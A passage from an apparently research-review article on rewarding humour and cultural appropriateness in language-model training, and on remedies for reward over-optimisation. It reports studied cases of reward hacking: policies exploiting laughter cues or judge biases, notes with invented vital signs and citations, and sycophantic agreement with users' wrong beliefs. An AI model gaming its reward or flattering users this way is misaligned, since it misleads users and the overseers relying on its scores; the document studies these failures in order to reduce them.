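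A gain of 0.0092 is about 0.17 nats, which makes laughter roughly 18% more likely. A policy could have gained far more under the original scorer by adding "Haha!" to its replies.

The humour gain accounts for only about 0.003 of the 0.0903 improvement in the evaluation score. Most of the rest came from replies that stayed on topic, repeated less and passed the formatting checks. Conversations that scored zero fell from 184 to 110 out of 1,000. This resembles the maths experiments in which the policy improved on whichever reward was easiest to earn, although here the easier improvements were useful.

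Giving humour more weight did not solve the problem in the second run. When Larson rescored those conversations with the revised filter, the humour gain fell from 0.0032 to 0.0001, so the policy's small gain may have come from laughter cues.

Larson did not collect human ratings of the trained models' replies, so it is unknown whether people would find the final model funnier or would have noticed a difference if it had reached the target.

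### Jokes that users have already heard

A joke is usually less funny the second time. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT and found that more than 90% were the same 25 jokes. Each of the 25 might be good, but a user who asks for a joke every day will soon hear repeats. Scoring each response separately would miss this repetition, as with OpenAI's goblins, where a reward for playfulness partly became a reward for one word.

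Later models can write new jokes when the request rules out old ones. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) ran a humour competition, *SemEval-2026 Task 1*, in which each joke had to meet a condition such as using a rare pair of words or relating to a recent headline, so a memorised joke would rarely fit. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the organisers ran with simple prompts as a baseline, tied for first place in every part.

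Requests without such conditions still produce limited variety. In the experiments on verbalized sampling, jokes about a single topic received low ratings for variety. Developers can generate many jokes and discard near-duplicates, but then they need a reliable way to pick the funniest one.

### Do people agree about what is funny?

One option is to have an LLM judge choose the best jokes. Ajayi and Mitra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way in *HumorGen*. Two larger models wrote 24 jokes for each prompt in the style of six personas, including an absurdist and a cynic. Llama 3.3 70B compared the jokes in pairs and ranked them, and the small model learned to imitate the top ten. Further training on the rankings with DPO brought no clear improvement, and an offline variant of GRPO made the model slightly worse, even when the same judge scored the results.

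Three people then compared 60 pairs of jokes without knowing which model had written them. They all agreed on 19 pairs (31.7%). If they had chosen by tossing coins, with no ties allowed, they would all have agreed 25% of the time. The pairs were deliberately difficult because both jokes were of high quality, so agreement would probably be higher between a good joke and a bad one.

The LLM judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of the pairs, which the paper describes as well above chance. But with only 60 pairs, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the true rate could be 50%. The paper reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, but this calculation counts the judge as one of the raters.

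Raters often disagree about how funny a joke is, so part of its score depends on who rates it. Collecting more votes gives a more precise average, but it doesn't help a user whose taste is far from that average.

In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra also trained their model further on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli, and its rating fell from 1084 to 653. On that scale, the earlier version would win about 92% of comparisons between the two. They explain that stand-up material is written for live delivery and loses its effect on the page. The earlier version may also have had an advantage because it had learned from jokes that an LLM judge favoured, and LLM judges also produced the ratings. Without human ratings of both versions, it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the jokes being less funny.

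### Language models share a sense of humour

Language models' judgments of jokes are closer to each other's than to people's. For *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) used records of an online version of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card. The record of each round included the ten cards on offer and the one a human player picked. The researchers gave 4,947 rounds to five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.

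The models picked the same card as the player 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice. Always picking the card most popular with players would have matched 19% of the time, even though this rule ignores how well a card fits the sentence. The rule does, however, use information from past games that the models did not have.

These low figures do not prove that the models judge humour poorly. Only one person played each round, so nobody knows how often a second person would have picked the same card. If people differ as much over these cards as the raters did in *HumorGen*, even a model that perfectly matched the average player's taste would fail to predict most individual choices.

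Pairs of models, by contrast, picked the same card 21–45% of the time. Some of this agreement came from shared habits. Four of the five models chose cards about bodily functions and anatomy in 31–40% of rounds, compared with 21% for people. All five chose fewer cards about politics or identity than people did. Card order also affected the choices, with DeepSeek favouring the third position and Grok the last.

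Fettach and colleagues then tried to predict each model's choice from the cards' topics and positions, without using the sentence the card had to complete. They were right more than a third of the time for Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini. A policy trained against one of these models could therefore earn reward by choosing a favoured topic, whether or not the joke worked. A second LLM judge with the same habits might not reveal the problem.

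*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) used two LLM judges to rank nine models by how funny they were. The reported correlation implies that the judges disagreed on the order of only 2 of the 36 pairs. This agreement makes the ranking reproducible, but it could come from biases the judges share.

The same paper documents several of these biases. When LLM judges scored jokes one at a time, they gave them similar scores. When the judges compared pairs, some preferred longer jokes or jokes by models from their own family. Ajayi and Mitra concluded that no LLM judge evaluates humour reliably by default. They excluded the worst configurations and asked the remaining judges to identify comic mechanisms and flaws as well as choose a winner. In a small comparison with people, these judges agreed with humans about as often as humans agreed with each other, which is a low standard when both jokes are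 good.

### Can a model learn an audience's taste?

A model trained on an audience's ratings may predict what that audience finds funny much better than a general-purpose judge without that data. Poor results from general-purpose judges therefore don't prove that humour is impossible to reward.

The largest test of this idea uses the New Yorker's weekly cartoon caption contest, in which readers submit captions and visitors to a website rate them as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) released more than 250 million ratings of over 2.2 million captions, collected over eight years. Each caption has about 114 ratings on average, so the scores reflect the tastes of far more than three annotators.

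The researchers also used the ratings to train models to write captions. Reinforcement learning had a lower overall win rate than best-of-n. DPO had a higher win rate than the original model when only each model's best caption counted. These experiments are old, and stronger models might give a different result.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, produced the best evidence that a model can learn an audience's sense of humour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 contests and tested it on 100 other contests. The easier test paired a caption from the crowd's top ten with one from ranks 1,000 to 1,009, and the harder test paired one from ranks 30 to 39 with one from ranks 300 to 309. Five well-known experts associated with the contest, including cartoonists and editors, also judged 50 pairs of each kind.

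| Judge | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with prompting only | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the crowd's rankings | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average expert | 78% | 61.6% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

The best expert was Bob Mankoff, who created the contest. Fine-tuning on a few thousand comparisons brought the model close to his accuracy on the easier pairs.

Other approaches helped much less. Zhou and colleagues wrote nine prompts instructing models to judge captions as a particular person, such as a lawyer, a literature student or Mankoff. The best prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only 3 percentage points in a test of 200 pairs. The researchers also gave the judging model explanations of each caption written by another model, o1-preview. A humour expert found that over 85% of the explanations captured what was funny, but the prompted model still did poorly on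 the harder pairs. A model can apparently explain a joke well without being able to predict how much a given audience will like it.

The experts in the comparison picked the caption they found funnier, while the fine-tuned model had been trained to predict the crowd's choice. An expert whose taste differed from the crowd's would therefore lose points without making a mistake. The experts also saw slightly different pairs of captions from the model. The result is good evidence that the model learned the crowd's taste, but weaker evidence that it understands humour as well as an expert.

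Accuracy of 63.2% on the harder pairs is a more serious limitation for training, because the responses that GRPO compares may be as hard to tell apart as captions ranked 30th and 300th. Zhou and colleagues suggest using their model to improve joke writing, but did not train a policy against it. The model might be useful for picking captions from a large set but still be easy to exploit in longer training.

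### What happens with a different audience

The SemEval-2026 competition provides a test of whether one audience's taste carries over to another. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, built preference models from votes on Reddit jokes, choices by paid assessors, and 2,543 comparisons from their own website, Humor Arena. They asked a language model to describe how the jokes in each pair differed, and grouped the descriptions into 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humour. A language model then compared new pairs on these features, and a simple regression estimated how much each feature mattered to the audience.

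| Trained on | Accuracy on Reddit votes | Accuracy on assessors' choices | Accuracy on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Assessors' choices | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

A language model asked which joke was better, without learning from ratings, scored between 32% and 41% on the three sources, below the 50% expected from guessing. Learning from ratings therefore made a large difference. But the model that learned from Reddit was almost useless on the other two sources, even though it was the most accurate on its own source.

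Differences in taste may not explain the whole loss. The sources contain different kinds of joke, and Reddit votes depend partly on when a joke is posted and how many people see it. The model trained on assessors' choices transferred better, and was more accurate on Reddit than on its own source. Some preferences, such as for a clear punchline, seem widely shared. Rewarding these could help many users, but it would miss much of what makes a joke suit a particular person.

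For the competition, Tikhonov and Ivanov generated 50 jokes per request with several leading models, removed those that broke the rules or were too similar, and used the Humor Arena model to choose among the rest. Their system ranked first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. However, Castro and colleagues found that simple prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for first in all three languages, and that most elaborate systems beat them only slightly, if at all. Selection therefore produced little measurable benefit.

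Anyone on the internet could vote in the MWAHAHA Competition, according to its *Results* page. Tikhonov and Ivanov had no ratings from those voters to train on, so they used Humor Arena, the closest substitute they had. Their work was therefore not a full test of learning from an audience's own ratings.

Taste may also fail to carry over from one form of humour to another. Before settling on predicted laughter, Larson considered a reward model trained on the New Yorker ratings. It learned to rank captions from new contests, but when it scored replies in the office conversations, it tended to rank them in the opposite order to the audience model. In a small review, one author judged the audience model's choices better more often, though in some pairs neither reply was funny. Unlike a caption, which has to work on its own beside a drawing, a reply has to suit what the other person has just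 written.

For the wedding toast, the developer would need ratings of speeches, ideally from people like the two families. The New Yorker contest has millions of ratings from readers who chose to take part, but the grandparents at this wedding have never rated anything. The best evidence of whether the toast was funny would be their laughter, which would come only after the speech.

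## Why is cultural appropriateness hard to reward?

A remark can suit one audience and offend another. To reward cultural appropriateness, a reward model has to have learned the relevant norm, detect whether it applies to this user, and check that the response follows it without reducing the user to a stereotype. Most tests mainly measure whether the model has learned the norm, because they name the culture in the prompt and treat a reference source as correct. Reward models make many mistakes even on these tests, and people from the same country often disagree about the right answer.

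### One toast, two families

Suppose two men send the wedding toast request described earlier, word for word. Both get the same draft, which greets everyone by first name and starts the bus-stop story in the second sentence. In one family, speakers always greet the oldest relatives first and by title, so the grandparents feel slighted. In the other, the grandparents have lived in Leeds for forty years, go by their first names and would find a formal greeting stiff. The draft suits only the second family, but it gets the same score both times.

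Teaching a reward model more about Nigeria and Korea would not solve this. If it had learned that titles are customary, it would favour them for both families and be wrong about the second. It might also favour a toast full of national dishes and proverbs because these show awareness of both cultures, even if they embarrassed everyone in the room.

### The CARB benchmark

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts. Each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%. It covers ten cultures and labels them by language. English stands for the United States and Britain, Spanish for Spain and Mexico, and Arabic for Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan.

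| Domain | Prompts | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense knowledge | 2,080 | Customs, such as tipping in China |
| Values | 2,496 | A survey question, answered as someone from the country |
| Linguistics | 2,000 | Idioms and other expressions |
| Safety | 2,000 | Insulting or toxic text |

The LLM judge Qwen3-235B scored highest overall, at 76.5%, and the best classifier reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 73.0%. LLM judges took seven of the top ten places, but in English a classifier led with 77.5%, and the best judge scored 71.5%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the English linguistics responses differed only slightly and that the judges tended to rate several polite answers as equally good. The top score was 85.3% in German and 70.4% in Arabic.

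Safety was the easiest domain, with most scores around 80%, and values was the hardest. Safety may be easy because it often has little to do with culture. In one Spanish example, the prompt is a foul-mouthed message about federal agents arresting a hacker, and the correct response is to object to the swearing. The item doesn't specify a country, and a similar objection would probably count as correct in most of the other languages.

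### Does CARB predict the results of training?

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 different reward models, using GRPO and 15,000 prompts in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. GPT-4o graded the policies' answers on two tests of cultural knowledge, BLEnD and OMGEval. The reward models' accuracy on CARB explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' scores (r² above 0.6).

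For comparison, they used *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), a machine translation of RewardBench into 23 languages. Compared with English, accuracy fell by 3% on average for LLM judges and by more than 8% for classifiers. The ten best models lost an average of 2.3 points on reasoning and 6.2 on chat, where one classifier lost 20.8. Gureja and colleagues removed prompts containing English-specific concepts that were hard to translate, so M-RewardBench tests whether a reward model can judge similar content in another language, but omits some of the content that differs most between cultures.

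M-RewardBench accuracy explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained policies' scores, but this figure depends on one doubtful entry. The 17 results list the reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B twice, with different scores, and the second entry has an M-RewardBench accuracy of 31%. Guessing would score about 50%, and the other entries range from 60% to 92%. Without the second entry, r² for M-RewardBench rises from 0.02 to 0.35 on BLEnD and from 0.04 to 0.23 on OMGEval, while r² for CARB stays at about 0.65 to 0.68. M-RewardBench, the translated benchmark, therefore has some predictive value, though less than CARB.

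A second comparison has a similar problem. Twenty reward models each picked the best of 16 answers from four policies, and their success had rank correlations of 0.34 to 0.83 with CARB and 0.02 to 0.41 with M-RewardBench. Their success should be the same in both sets of results, since only the benchmark changes. Yet for one policy's answers on BLEnD, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B comes second in one set and twelfth in the other, so at least one set probably contains errors.

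The stronger result is that reward models with higher CARB scores tend to produce policies that better answer questions about cultures. Even this result is about knowledge, and nobody asked users whether the policies' behaviour suited them.

### Surface features

A reward model can pick the right response for the wrong reason, for example because it contains the word "Chinese". To test for this, Zhang and colleagues took 100 items each from the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish parts of the benchmark and changed the right responses in four ways. They replaced the central cultural idea with a different one, removed the name of the culture, translated the response into another language, or rephrased it without changing its meaning. A good reward model's scores should shift a lot after the first change and much less after the others.

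Three of the ten models tested, one classifier and two large LLM judges, reacted more to the change of idea than to surface features. The other seven did the opposite.

But some of those score changes are reasonable. A response that says "people" instead of "Chinese people" is less clear about whom it means, and someone who asks a question in Chinese usually doesn't want the answer in Spanish. Of the three surface changes, rephrasing is the fairest test, and it affected scores least.

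The test's example also shows how knowledge can turn into stereotype. The question is which beliefs about Chinese people are true. The correct response is that they value collectivism and put the group's interests first, and the altered version is that they are individualists. A reward model passes if it strongly prefers the correct response, although both responses generalise about more than a billion people.

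In another test, responses were translated into ten languages while the prompts were left unchanged. Scores for the same content varied with the language. A classifier built on the Chinese model Qwen was most consistent when the prompt was in Chinese, while classifiers built on Llama and Gemma were most consistent when it was in English. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the mix of languages in pretraining is responsible. If so, the choice of base model also determines which users' languages the reward model handles most reliably.

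### Writing cultural criteria before judging

The same researchers developed Think-as-Locals to make reward models rely less on surface features. In this method, a generative reward model writes a weighted rubric for the prompt, explains why the criteria matter, compares two responses against them and picks one. The researchers train the model with GRPO. The reward is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, plus a term for how much the written reasoning raises the model's own probability of the correct verdict. This term favours criteria that lead towards the right answer.

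On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 62.6% to 78.8%, above the 76.0% of the far larger Qwen3-235B. A 32-billion-parameter version rose from 71.4% to 84.3%. Gains were smaller for other model families, at 8.7 points for Gemma, 7.2 for Llama and 6.5 for Mistral. After training, the Qwen model was also more sensitive to changes in ideas and less sensitive to surface changes.

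Much of the improvement may have come from the training data. Of about 34,700 training examples, 15,459 came from material that the researchers had set aside while building CARB. When they retrained a rival reasoning model, RM-R1, on their data, its score rose from 54.6% to 75.5%. Think-as-Locals scored 3.3 points higher than the retrained model.

The published example of its reasoning is also not very specific to the culture. The question is which observation about Chinese etiquette is most accurate. One answer says guests should arrive on time, and the other says they should arrive slightly late. The original model chose lateness, while the trained model correctly chose punctuality. The trained model first wrote a rubric that gave 60% of the weight to accuracy, 30% to relevance and 10% to completeness, criteria that would also fit a question about chemistry. It chose correctly because it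 had learned, either before or during this training, that guests should be punctual.

Zhang and colleagues also tried training a policy with the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge. The reward peaked at about step 100 and then fell, while the policy's output became more random. They call this reward hacking, but unstable training seems a more likely explanation, because hacking would normally keep the training reward high while quality fell.

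### What counts as the right answer?

Strong language models wrote CARB's right responses using a reference text about the culture in question. For the wrong responses, models were given a text on the same topic about a different culture. For a prompt about China, that text might describe the United States or Mexico. A reward model can therefore do well by recognising which answer matches the reference. This ability is useful, but users seldom have to choose between an answer about their own country and one about another. They are more likely to get an answer that describes the right country but misjudges the situation.

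Three student annotators checked samples of the responses after reading the source material, using translations back into languages they knew. They were therefore often checking whether a response matched that material. The paper's main text reports agreement of over 80%, but its appendix gives 81% for the wrong responses and only 72% for the right ones, which suggests that people judge falsehood more consistently than cultural appropriateness.

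Answers in the values domain come from the World Values Survey, which covers people's beliefs in many countries. In one prompt, the model has to play a Japanese person and rate, from 1 to 10, the claim that science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable. The survey value for Japan was 8, from 1,353 respondents. The right response is a rating of about 8, with mentions of bullet trains, robot vacuum cleaners and heated-water toilet seats. One of the wrong responses is a rating of 1, with the argument that modern life has lost its simplicity and peace of mind.

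Some Japanese people surely hold that view. The benchmark marks it wrong because it is far from the national figure, so a reward model that scores well has learned what is typical of a country. That would not help a user in Tokyo who dislikes gadgets and could reasonably find the mention of the toilet seats patronising.

### When politeness is the wrong answer

*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test because its scenarios hint at a norm without stating it. Language models wrote the 4,192 scenarios from 1,629 norms collected from 19 cultures. In one, colleagues in a German office give a departing employee a present. The right advice is to open it in front of them, and the wrong advice is to thank everyone warmly and open it later in private. General reward models preferred the wrong advice, which was just as polite.

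This was part of a wider pattern. The researchers had seven general reward models choose among responses to each prompt in CultureForest, a benchmark from earlier work.

| Method of choosing | Best of 8 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Best general reward model | 56.7 | 56.2 |
| Worst general reward model | 55.3 | 54.5 |
| CRISP reward model, 4 billion parameters | 59.5 | 60.2 |

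All seven models did worse than random choice, and they got worse when they had more responses to choose from. They therefore tended to pick responses that were less appropriate than average, and a larger set gave them more of these to pick. On the researchers' own benchmark, NormCompass, the same models did about as well as random choice or better.

Training with GRPO produced a much larger drop. Optimising Qwen3-4B against a general reward model cut its CultureForest score from 56.2 to 24.0, while optimising it against the CRISP reward model raised the score to 57.6. But the model trained with the general reward model also improved on NormCompass, from 3.27 to 3.52 out of 5, so its cultural competence is very unlikely to have collapsed. Broken formatting may explain part of the drop, since Yuan and colleagues attribute a smaller loss in another run to invalid output.

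The CRISP reward model learned from comparisons labelled by an LLM judge that was given the hidden norm. Its advantage on NormCompass is weak evidence because the same kind of judge, given the same information, scores that benchmark. The gain on CultureForest is more convincing, though small. In both cases, the prompt names the culture and the right answer assumes that the norm applies, so a German employee who hates being watched while opening presents would get the same advice as everyone else.

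### People judge their own country differently

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) studied how often real people depart from such norms. They asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States about situations where a local norm conflicts with a personal preference, such as when a guest feels uncomfortable taking off their shoes in a host's home. Participants chose what they would do themselves and what they thought was socially appropriate.

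Annotators agreed with each other least when the situation was set in their own country. Outsiders may know only the general rule, while locals also know its exceptions and the people who ignore it. Annotators from elsewhere could therefore agree more despite understanding less, in which case high agreement would be weak evidence that a cultural benchmark is correct.

Participants also answered the two questions differently. In Brazil and India, they were more willing to follow a personal preference themselves than they thought was appropriate. In the United States and South Africa, the opposite was true. Rewarding what people call appropriate would therefore miss some of what they would choose for themselves.

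Language models often matched the majority's choice but were poor at identifying which situations divided people. The best correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's disagreement was 0.24. Telling a model to answer as someone of a given country, age and gender did not reliably help. It reduced the error in the rate of following preferences from 0.188 to 0.146 for Qwen, but increased it from 0.092 to 0.128 for DeepSeek. The study was in English and gave participants only two options, which excluded compromises such as asking the host for slippers.

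If annotators represent some groups' opinions better than others, choosing a different reward model may not correct the imbalance. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared the scores that reward models gave to survey answers with the opinions of different demographic groups. Each group had a similar rank across all the models tested, so a group that one model represented poorly tended to be represented poorly by the others too.

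### One reward for everyone, for each culture or for each user?

Training on a single reward for all users can produce a model that gives everyone the style the majority prefers. Suppose 70% of users come from country A, where 80% prefer a toast that uses first names, and 30% come from country B, where 80% prefer titles. Overall, 62% prefer first names. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices would score first names 0.49 points higher (ln(0.62/0.38)). With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, a policy that started out using each style half the time would end up using first names over 99% of the time.

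If the policy always used the style with the higher reward, the share of users who got the style they preferred would be:

| | Country A | Country B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for all | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| One reward per country | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| One reward per user, if accurate | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) summarises several attempts to avoid the problem in the first row. MaxMin-RLHF learns a mixture of reward models for groups with different preferences, and Modular Pluralism combines a base model with specialised models of particular communities.

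The case for a single reward is that many preferences are shared, and the developer never has to guess a user's culture. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, by Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), gives this case some support. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a general reward model on preferences from seven countries. The table shows how often each version predicted the choices of people from the country, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

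| | Average of seven countries | Mexico | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 58.6% | 51.6% | 64.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the country's preferences | 62.1% | 60.9% | 61.8% |
| Their method, SCPO | 63.4% | 63.4% | 64.2% |

Mexico gained a lot from having its own reward model, while ordinary fine-tuning made predictions for South Africa slightly worse. SCPO concentrates on comparisons where the country's annotators disagree with the general model, but gives less weight to strong disagreements. The weight of a comparison is:

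min(e^((r(preferred) − r(rejected))/T), 1)

Here r is the general model's score and T controls how quickly the weight falls. With T = 1, a comparison has a weight of 0.61 if the general model scores the country's preferred response half a point lower than the other response, and 0.05 if it scores it three points lower.

Oh and colleagues argue that strong disagreements are more likely to be errors or extreme views. But they could also be the points on which a culture differs most from the mainstream, in which case the method would suppress what it was meant to learn. On a test set of distinctively national preferences, the SCPO models matched the annotators only 29% of the time. Training only on disagreements, without the weighting, raised this to 63% but reduced overall accuracy to 47%.

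Even with separate rewards, a model's answers for different cultural groups can also become more and more alike. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) therefore proposes measuring both how well a model matches each group and how different its answers for the groups remain.

A separate reward for each user would avoid treating everyone in a country as if they had the same preferences. One method, PAL, describes each user as a weighted mixture of typical preference patterns, so it needs only a few examples from a new user, which is usually all that is available. In PRISM, the dataset that Oh and colleagues used, the median annotator completed six conversations. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a dataset with a median of 26, in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. It also used deliberately varied candidate responses, because annotators can't reveal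 different tastes when the options are nearly the same.

Even a perfect model of the user would not be enough to judge the wedding toast. The user may love jokes about his brother's new in-laws, and a reward fitted to his taste would encourage them. But neither his past ratings nor the average Korean's opinion would predict how the bride's grandmother would react.

The policy could ask the user how the two families greet their elders and what they joke about, but current cultural rewards give it little reason to. CARB's correct answers are mostly finished statements, and CRISP's grading instructions give no credit for merely suggesting checking local customs or preferences.

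## Which remedies narrow the gap, and what do they cost?

Developers who have to train on an imperfect reward can limit how hard the policy optimises it, improve the reward, or look for its flaws before training starts. All three approaches have produced measurable gains. They require computation or expert time, or reduce the improvement from training, and several of these methods only delay over-optimisation.

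### Stopping before quality falls

In the gold-model experiment, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty can fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. Both remedies limit useful changes as well as harmful ones. *PIRA* (2025), which introduces a way of training reward models, notes that these remedies often keep the policy from learning all it could.

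Early stopping requires some sign that quality has peaked, and the training reward doesn't provide one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with an LLM judge scoring each response against a rubric. When GPT-4o-mini judged the medical responses, the trained model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200. By step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain on the benchmark, although the judge's scores had kept rising.

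The researchers also developed a stopping signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in view, and a program measures how much less likely the policy would be to write the same responses without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four training runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where a panel of three stronger models gave the policy its best scores. But the panel used the same rubric, so the signal can't show whether the rubric leaves something out.

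### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels out some of those mistakes. A developer can also use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree.

Suppose four reward models score a medical answer from the earlier example that cites an invented trial and has a true quality of −2. If one model gives it a 5 and the other three correctly give it −2, the average is −0.25, and the answer will rarely win. If all four give it a 5, the average and the lowest score are both 5, and there is no disagreement to penalise.

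*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reported that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because some errors are common to every member. It also found that ensembles work better when their members already differ before they are fine-tuned on preferences, according to a summary in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026).

A standard formula shows how much shared error reduces the value of extra members. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of this many independent models:

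J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine LLM judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but if their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

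A developer also cannot find an error that all the reward models share by studying their scores. If every model overrates a response by two points, the scores are the same as if the response were really two points better. Afrin and Shihab proved that detecting such errors requires either outside evidence, such as human labels or a verifier, or further assumptions about the errors.

In another test, five judging models each chose among 32 answers that a very small language model had written for each school maths problem. Choosing by the average of their scores gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single model, a difference within the margin of error. A perfect judge would have reached about 37%. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not measurably improve on the plain average. Averaging did make the scores less inflated, which is useful when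 a developer uses them to judge whether training is working.

Running an ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one of the same size, and a weak member can make the result worse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, averaged the scores of an ordinary reward model and one that scored separate attributes such as correctness and verbosity. The pair resisted reward hacking in PPO but did worse than an ordinary reward model alone in best-of-n. Training one model to produce both kinds of score worked better in both settings and required only one pass per response. The gold standard was a larger reward model rather than human judgment, a weakness these results share with other synthetic experiments.

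### Telling excellent responses from good ones

Some of a reward model's mistakes affect training much more than others, though its accuracy figure counts them all equally. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies the original probability of a response with reward r by e^(r/β) and rescales. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, 63% of that policy's responses come from the tenth with the highest rewards and only 0.7% from the lower half, so mistakes among poor responses hardly matter.

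*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concluded from a similar analysis that a reward mainly needs to rank the best responses correctly. Its analysis assumes that equally good responses get equal rewards, so it leaves out biases such as a preference for longer responses.

One way to make rewards better at distinguishing among the best responses is to have GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, which is then used to score responses from strong models. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring responses and adds criteria that separate them. In one case, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms were tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Repeating the process refines the rubric further.

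They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on the resulting rubrics. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family.

| Training | General requests | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a strong model's responses | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Rubric refined with one pair of good responses | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
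| Rubric refined with one pair of excellent responses | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Rubric refined with four varied pairs of excellent responses | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

On general and health requests, training with the initial rubric did worse than simple imitation, so the gain over imitation came from refining the rubric. However, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons. The health model also improved on HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria, scoring 0.300 with the initial rubric and 0.351 with the most refined one.

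Even the refined rubrics often failed to separate strong responses. They agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 48% of pairs of strong responses, up from 40%, with ties counted as errors. Quality still fell in long training runs, but much later. The method also requires responses from models better than the one being trained, which a developer training the strongest model may not have.

### Labelling the responses that training will favour

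Expert labels can correct a judge, but only if the experts see the responses it scores wrongly. In the invented-trial example, a reviewer who read 100 ordinary answers would have a 10% chance of seeing an invented trial, although after training nearly every answer might contain one.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) introduced envelope sampling to narrow the gap. The developer first works out which responses a policy optimised against the current judge would give. Experts label a few of these, and the developer uses the labels to correct the judge before the real training begins.

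The sampling also favours the optimised policy's less likely responses, in case the judge has several different flaws. It chooses each response in proportion to:

p / (p + (1 − p)·e^(−c))

Here p is the optimised policy's probability of giving the response. The number c is larger when the developer plans to optimise harder or allows for bigger errors in the judge. Suppose there are two possible answers, the optimised policy would give the wrong one 10% of the time, and c is 4. The values are then 0.86 for the wrong answer and almost 1 for the right one, so 46% of the labels go to the wrong answer.

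In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete documentation, including vital signs such as blood pressure, so it overrated notes with invented readings. The researchers labelled eight notes, had another model rewrite the judge's rubric using the labels, and trained Qwen3-4B with DPO.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
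|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Eight well-chosen labels prevented the damage, but the notes were hardly better than before training. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for physicians, supplying both the labels and the quality ratings.

The second experiment tested sycophancy by having a model answer trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief. The model could give either the correct answer or the user's, and at first it was wrong 3.1% of the time. Optimising it against a judge that rewarded agreement raised the error rate to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary responses, the rate was still above 33%, because 97% of the labelled responses were correct. After 256 labels on envelope samples, it was 2.1%.

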